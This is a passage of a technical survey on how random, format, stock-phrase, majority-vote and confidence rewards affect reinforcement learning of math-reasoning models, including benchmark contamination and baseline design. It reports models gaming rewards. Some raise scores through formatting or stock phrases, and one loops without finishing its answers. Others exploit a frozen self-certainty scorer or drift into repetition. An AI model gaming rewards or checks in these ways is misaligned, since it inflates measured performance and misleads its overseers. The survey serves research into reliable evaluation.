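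Mao and colleagues found a counterexample using synthetic arithmetic problems that were also unlikely to be in any training data. Random rewards raised one OLMo checkpoint's accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Most of their other checkpoints gained far less or got worse, so two Qwen runs without a gain are weak evidence that random rewards never help on new problems.

As further evidence of recall, the researchers report that Qwen's responses to MATH-500 changed less during training than its responses to the arithmetic problems. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, responses before and after random-reward training scored 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both arithmetic sets. But long calculations full of changing digits would probably overlap less whether or not Qwen had memorized MATH-500.

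Under random rewards, clipping favours tokens that were already likely. The numbers in Qwen's MATH-500 answers mostly had high probabilities, while the probabilities of those in its ten-step answers were more spread out. This could explain why random rewards favour remembered answers, but a number can also have a high probability because it is easy to work out.

### Gains without signs of recall

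*Mirage or Method* challenges the contamination account. The researchers applied the same completion test to KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any question from its Operation problems, even when given the first 80% of it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on other logic puzzles and tested them on the Operation problems.

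| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Format only | 37.2% | 68.8% |
| Random | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Incorrect | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Correct | 82.4% | 76.0% |

Llama gains almost as much from a reward for format alone as from random rewards, so it may only have learned to format its answers correctly. Formatting explains less of Qwen's gain, which was 26.4 points with random rewards and 10.0 with the format reward.

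Uninformative rewards mostly failed on tasks the models were bad at. On BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning problems, random rewards lowered Qwen's score from 45.2% to 32.7%. Each figure appears to come from a single run, but the Operation result is hard to explain by recall. Such gains therefore probably do not require contamination, although it may explain part of them on MATH-500.

### Looking for recall inside the model

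In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the point inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B where recall might begin. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately and is thought to store facts. The researchers compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. They labelled a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if the model got it right both times.

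The first test measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. On MATH-500, training on incorrect rewards lowered Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers but raised it on the full text of question and answer. For Llama and OLMo, it raised perplexity on both.

Yan and colleagues then ran the original model while replacing its activity at one layer with the trained model's. Replacing MLP output corrected many more answers than replacing attention output. The effect stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. The model's internal states for leaked and stable questions also moved apart fastest in layers 18 to 20. They concluded that these three layers trigger the recall of an answer and that layers 21 and 22 adapt the model to that signal.

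To test whether the gains come from memorized test questions, the researchers put the original MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

| MLP weights | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 21–22 kept from training | 80% | 32% |
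| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500. Accuracy on stable questions hardly changed, and accuracy on LiveMathBench's "leaked" questions stayed at 70%. These layers clearly contribute to the gain, but three details make it doubtful that the gain comes from recalling memorized test questions.

First, the label "leaked" means only that an answer changed from wrong to right, which would also happen if the model had learned to finish its solutions. The original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong, so whether it gets many of them right must depend on how it is prompted or sampled. Second, MinervaMath shows the same pattern as MATH-500, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of the text. Third, the trained model seems to have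 learned from Shao and colleagues' supposedly incorrect answer keys, many of which Zhu and Kang later found to be correct, so some of its improvement may be ordinary learning.

Yan and colleagues also changed the activity of ten neurons at a time while the model was answering. At layer 18, turning them down lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and turning them up raised it by 4.4. However, the method favoured neurons linked to the tokens of the correct answer, and strengthening those could raise accuracy whether the model had remembered the answer or worked it out. On LiveMathBench, the same changes had no consistent effect, which is some evidence for recall.

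In a more selective test, a classifier checked the activity at layer 19 for signs of leakage, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons only when it found them. It found them on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right. The model still answered 109 of the 128 correctly, so accuracy on them fell from 100% to 85.2%. The classifier found no signs of leakage on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so accuracy there was unchanged. It may have detected recall, or just the style of MATH-500 questions.

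### A distilled Llama and a smaller Qwen

Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because the effect is not limited to Qwen models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained about as much on MATH-500 from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They also note that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less, although it may be contaminated too.

They concede, however, that the distilled model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The base is a Llama model, and Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8% of the questions, so the base probably contributes little recall. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is a greater concern because its solutions could have passed on memorized answers. The distilled model therefore has little value as a clean comparison. Running the completion test on it would show how much of MATH-500 it has memorized.

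The smaller Qwen model is also weak evidence. Smaller models tend to memorize less, and Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of leakage in the 1.5B model than in the 7B, so we would expect a smaller gain if contamination were the cause.

Chen and colleagues add that only the test is contaminated, because their training questions, from DeepScaleR, do not appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. But DeepScaleR draws on past AMC and AIME problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 42% of the AMC questions it was tested on, so it may well have been trained on older ones too. Even if only the test is contaminated, recall can still raise the score.

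Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unresolved because the competing studies used different prompts, models and clipping. The best evidence suggests that recall contributes to the gains, which are missing on newer tests, but is not the whole explanation, given the Operation results.

### Consequences for noise tolerance

Contamination also affects experiments that measure how much noise a model can tolerate. When Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 40% of its rewards flipped, its best score on MATH-500 fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-7B can complete 21.2% of the questions. If it answered those correctly from memory with or without noise, the loss on the remaining questions would be 4.86 points, not much more than the overall loss of 3.83.

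The starting score matters more. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, the model started at about 5%, so noise seemed to reduce the improvement by only a twentieth. But *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the untrained model scores 67.6% without a chat template. From that baseline, clean training added 8.25 points and noisy training added 4.42, so noise removed almost half the improvement. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test settings, but it suggests that much of the apparent tolerance to noise came from recovering what the model could already do, whether by recall or by reasoning.

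Newer Qwen models have the same problem. Qwen3-4B-Base, which Yang and colleagues trained with wrong answer keys, completed 21.8% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each question, and Qwen3-8B-Base completed 32.0%.

Contamination does not fully explain noise tolerance, however. Egashira and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-1.7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, and random errors still lowered its score by only a few points. Recalling memorized answers tends to hide damage, so contamination does not weaken findings of large losses. For example, the 9-point loss that Zhu and Kang found with wrong answer keys could be larger on questions the model had never seen.

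## Rewards for format, phrasing and self-agreement

Training on a correct reward improves a model partly for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as teaching it to finish its answers. Training the same model on a reward that ignores correctness shows how much of the improvement comes from these other effects. Subtracting the second model's score from the first's gives an estimate of how much checking the answers adds.

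Comparison with a reward for stock phrases alone makes a model seem less tolerant of noise. When Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of Qwen2.5-7B's rewards, its peak accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.85% to 72.02%. But rewarding only stock phrases produced a peak of 70.21%. Checking answers therefore added 5.64 points, and the noisy run kept only 1.81 of them, about a third. This fraction is rough because each score is a single peak.

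The subtraction also gives only a rough estimate, because the two kinds of gain do not add up. With true rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more Python, then less as its reasoning in prose improved. A reward for format alone would not produce this rise and fall.

### A reward for any boxed answer

The simplest control rewards every response that puts something in the box where the checker reads the answer. In Shao and colleagues' runs, this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 49.4% by 13.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% by 16.4 points. Both gains were a little under half of those from true rewards (29.1 and 34.4 points).

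The fraction depends on when training stops. Shao and colleagues also published scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at step 150, halfway through the runs.

| Reward | MATH-500 at step 150 | MATH-500 at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.2% | 78.5% |
| Majority answer of the untrained model | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Wrong answer key | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Any boxed answer | 71.4% | 63.2% |

Rewarding correctness seems to add 6.8 points over rewarding format at step 150 and 15.3 points at step 300. Almost all of the change comes from the format run getting worse, since the other scores hardly moved. Nobody has explained the decline. Once nearly every response has a box, the rare ones without it may get very large negative advantages and cause updates that have little to do with mathematics.

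This decline also affects the comparison with wrong answer keys. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on wrong keys finished 10.3 points ahead of the one trained on format, which suggests that it learned something from near-misses. However, its lead was 2.2 points halfway through training. Zhu and Kang verified that their keys were wrong, and their model finished 1.2 to 5.6 points below one trained on format alone. The format-trained model was also ahead when both had several attempts per problem.

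### How format can pass for reasoning

A grader gives no credit for an answer it cannot find, so a model can gain many points by stating its answers more clearly. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) measured this by running the same answer extractor on the outputs of a base model and its RLVR-trained successor. The extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's. Accuracy on the extracted answers was almost the same, at 55.8% and 56.7%.

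Multiplying the two figures gives overall scores of 30.6% and 43.0%, an apparent gain of 12.4 points. If accuracy had stayed at 55.8% and only the share of readable answers had risen, the score would have reached 42.3%. Readability therefore accounts for 11.7 of the 12.4 points. Some of those 11.7 points could still reflect real improvement, because the newly readable answers may belong to harder questions.

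In another comparison from the same paper, the extractor found no answer in 56 of a base model's 500 outputs. A more tolerant extractor found the correct answer in 43 of them, which raised the model's score from 78.4% to 87.0% without any training. Most of the 43 had the chosen option on its own line instead of in a box.

The gain from a format reward depends on the model. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained six models with GRPO, using separate runs to reward correct answers and to reward any answer in a valid mathematical format. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's MATH-500 scores, gives the format run's gain as a share of the correctness run's gain.

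| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.4% | 63.0% | 66.8% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 76.2% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 95% |
| OctoThinker-8B, based on Llama 3.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% | 64.6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.0% | 27.4% | 22.4% | 123% |
| Mathstral-7B, from Mistral | 51.4% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 6% |

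Qwen2.5-Math-7B's two runs had similar scores for about the first 15 steps, when the model made roughly 85% of its total improvement. The format run's score then barely changed over the next 100 steps. DeepSeek-Math's score of 1.0% before training is a poor measure of its mathematical ability, and Mathstral probably had few formatting problems to fix.

The high shares partly reflect weak results from the correctness runs used for comparison. Shao and colleagues reached 78.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B using true rewards, and measured against that score, the format reward's share falls from 92% to about 79%. Correctness also mattered more on hard problems. OctoThinker solved five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems after training with the correctness reward, but only one after training with the format reward.

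Xin and colleagues then added a reward for length. It is highest when a response uses half the 3,072-token limit and falls to −1 at the limit, and a badly formatted response can't earn a positive total. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 76.8% on MATH-500 both with and without clipping, slightly above the correctness run. A format reward consistently favors some responses over others, so unlike a random reward, it doesn't need clipping to push training in a particular direction.

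### Stock phrases

For their phrase reward, Lv and colleagues collected 40 phrases such as "First I need to" and scored responses on how often they used them, without checking the answers. Each appearance earned 0.025, up to a total of 1, and a penalty discouraged repeating the same phrase over and over.

The model's accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as it began to reason for a few steps, reconsider, and start again from another angle until it hit the 4,096-token limit without giving a final answer. In one example, it kept going after finding the correct answer. The reward encourages this because a response earns the maximum only after 40 phrases, or about one every 100 tokens up to the limit, and earns nothing for stopping.

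Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason before reinforcement learning and only needed encouragement to do so. The experiment supports this, with two reservations. First, they took the phrases from the outputs of a model trained on correct answers, so the reward carried some information about what successful training produces. Second, the gain looks enormous because the untrained model scored only about 5%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured the untrained model at 67.6% in a different test set-up, where rewarding the phrases added only 2.6 points.

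### The word "python", and forbidding it

Shao and colleagues also rewarded every response that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained it. Forcing the untrained model to begin with a sentence about Python had raised accuracy by 15 points, and training with this reward raised it by at least as much. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family gained little. The reward also produces fewer updates as the word becomes nearly universal. When 99% of responses contain it, every response earns the reward in about 85% of groups of 16, and those groups produce no update.

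They then combined other rewards with a ban, so that a response earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed:

- The format reward no longer improved the model.
- Wrong answer keys still gave the full gain on MATH-500, but a smaller one on AMC and AIME.
- True rewards still improved the model.

The format reward therefore worked on this model largely by encouraging code. In the ordinary format run, 93% of responses contained Python by step 150, and 83 of the 110 additional correct answers came from questions where the model switched from prose to Python. The result of the Python ban does not rule out a benefit from readable answers. The model's prose responses were right only 28% of the time before training, so losing Python could have roughly offset the gain from clearer answers.

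The ban helped models that use code badly. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote Python in 98% of its responses, got worse when rewarded only for format or only for matching wrong answer keys. With the ban, it gained 8.9 points from the format reward and 5.5 from the wrong keys. A control reward that ignores correctness can therefore help or harm a model depending on a habit nobody meant to reward, so tracking the model's style as well as its score is useful.

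### Why wrong answers can teach anything

Training with wrong answer keys raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 24.1 points, and Shao and colleagues offer two explanations. Many wrong answers are close to the right one, so the reward may reinforce mostly sound reasoning. Or the keys may act as a format reward, because a response can match a key only if it states an answer that the checker can parse.

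Zhu and Kang's results favour the format explanation. Near-misses should have given their verified wrong keys an advantage over rewarding format alone, but they had none. Their data also suggest a third explanation, that some of Shao and colleagues' keys were correct.

Format cannot fully explain the results for every model. Qwen2.5-7B is more accurate in prose than in code, and training with wrong answer keys moved it away from Python, as true rewards did but the format reward did not. Wrong keys probably had this effect because a response must reach one particular plausible answer to match a key, and the program output this model invented seldom did. Even a wrong key can therefore favour the more reliable of two methods.

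### Letting the model vote on the answer

Other rewards come from the model itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training uses 32 of those responses and rewards the ones that match the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 15.1 points on MATH-500, and two Mistral models gained 10.2 and 5.4.

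The method worked on AIME even though most of the labels were wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "Lucky Hit", where a wrong response still correctly receives zero reward because it usually differs from the wrong label too.

- On four questions, the most common answer is right, so all 32 rewards are right.
- On the other six, the most common answer is a wrong one that appears twice, and the other six responses give six different wrong answers. The two matching responses get a reward they should not, and the other six correctly get none. That makes 36 right rewards out of 48.

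Only 40% of the labels are correct, but 68 of the 80 rewards (85%) are. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues measured a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92% at the start of training. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total.

The 92% is only slightly higher than the roughly 87% that a checker would score by rejecting every response, because the untrained model was right only 12.9% of the time. The model would learn nothing from such a checker. Which responses get a reward matters more than how often the checker is right. On the six mislabelled questions in the example, every rewarded response is wrong, and GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73.

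As with wrong answer keys, the damage is probably limited because rare errors spread slowly and errors on different questions mostly cancel out. The rewarded responses all have a finished, readable answer, and Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty suggest that this shared format matters a great deal. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 questions and 36.3% of those at medium difficulty, so a lack of mathematical knowledge doesn't explain its low score on the easiest ones. Its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the 3,072-token limit. After training on those questions, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest questions and 16.8 points on the hardest.

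The trained models also scored higher than the original model's majority vote, by more than 20 points in one run on AMC. If training had only made the original model's most common answers more frequent, the trained models could at best have matched that vote. The most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many questions, as it would if more responses finished.

### Rewarding confidence

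Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for being sure of what it writes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared the main versions:

- Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from giving every token an equal chance, averaged over the response.
- Entropy minimization rewards low entropy at each token. A related version rewards the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote.
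- The probability reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems with each reward, and each reward failed differently. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses. At 90% per token, ten tokens have a combined probability of 35% and a hundred have 0.003%, so the model's answers became too brief. Averaging removes that incentive, but repeated text is easy to predict, so the entropy rewards led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

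Three of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues examined used confidence rewards, so some early reports of success may partly reflect badly measured starting scores.

### Collapse in longer training

In He and colleagues' runs, majority voting matched true rewards at first, but later the model agreed with itself more and more while its accuracy fell. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses, but training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data, even with the most stable settings. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. They also cite a run from another study in which response accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

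Evidence on self-certainty conflicts in the same way. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a frozen copy of the model scored the responses, and the model being trained learned to exploit this scorer near step 100. When the current model scored its own responses instead, training stayed stable for all 150 steps, but this setup also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

Over 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse when training on 32 or 128 questions, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. They suggest that with a small set the model memorizes a few answers without changing its general behaviour. A simpler possible explanation is that GRPO stops updating the model on a question once all the responses to it agree. This happens quickly with 32 questions, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which the responses still differ. In another run, almost all of the 32 majority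 labels were wrong, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose, similar to the gains from wrong answer keys.

The timing also depended on the model. With majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell to almost nothing by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for a Qwen model of similar size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions.

Average accuracy can hide the damage from majority-vote training. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi tracked individual problems during this training. They report that their three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. A model can raise its average by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved most of the time.

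Sampling more votes fixes only some of the errors in majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates labels that are wrong because the sample was small from those that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Outside evidence can help in such cases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the answers and gives more weight to the votes that pass. Gupta and Joshi report that this beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and test, even though only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool accepted were correct.

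### How the rewards compare

| Reward | What it mainly strengthens | How long the gain lasted | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Finished, readable answers; Python in Qwen2.5-Math | Flat after about 15 steps in one study; falling between steps 150 and 300 in another | Qwen, DeepSeek-Math and one Llama-based model; hardly at all in Mathstral |
| Stock phrases | Long, explicit reasoning | Fell after an early peak | Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with a reported result |
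| "python" | Reasoning in code | Few updates once nearly every response has the word | Qwen2.5-Math |
| Wrong answer key | Readable answers of a plausible kind | Steady to step 300 in one study; falling after about step 200 in another | Qwen; OLMo2-7B-SFT only with Python forbidden |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer | Stable on small sets; collapse by about 1,000 steps on large ones | Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models |
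| Self-certainty and entropy | Predictable wording | Early gains, then decline | Qwen3-1.7B in He and colleagues' comparison |

The majority-vote row leaves out Shao and colleagues' untuned runs of TTRL, which mostly failed outside the Qwen family.

### Baselines for a noise study

A study of corrupted rewards usually reports how close the noisy run came to the clean one. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding runs with random and format rewards, more than one model family, and tests newer than the models. The experiments above suggest what each comparison should look like:

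- **The untrained model at its best.** It needs a prompt that suits it and an extractor that can read its answers. Otherwise the noisy run gets credit for repairing the test conditions.
- **A format-only run of the same length.** The useful figure is (noisy − format)/(clean − format), calculated at several steps, because the format score may fall later on.
- **A random-reward run with the same clipping and number of updates.** This shows what the algorithm does to the model without any signal, and it needs several seeds.
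- **A clean run without the corrupted questions.** If half the answer keys are wrong, training on the correct half alone shows whether the wrong ones do harm or merely waste data.

Studies should report each run's final score as well as its peak, because the phrase reward's peak score is almost as high as a correct reward's. Studies that use majority labels should also report how many of the rewarded responses are correct, because the overall share of correct rewards can be 92% on a test where most of the labels are wrong.
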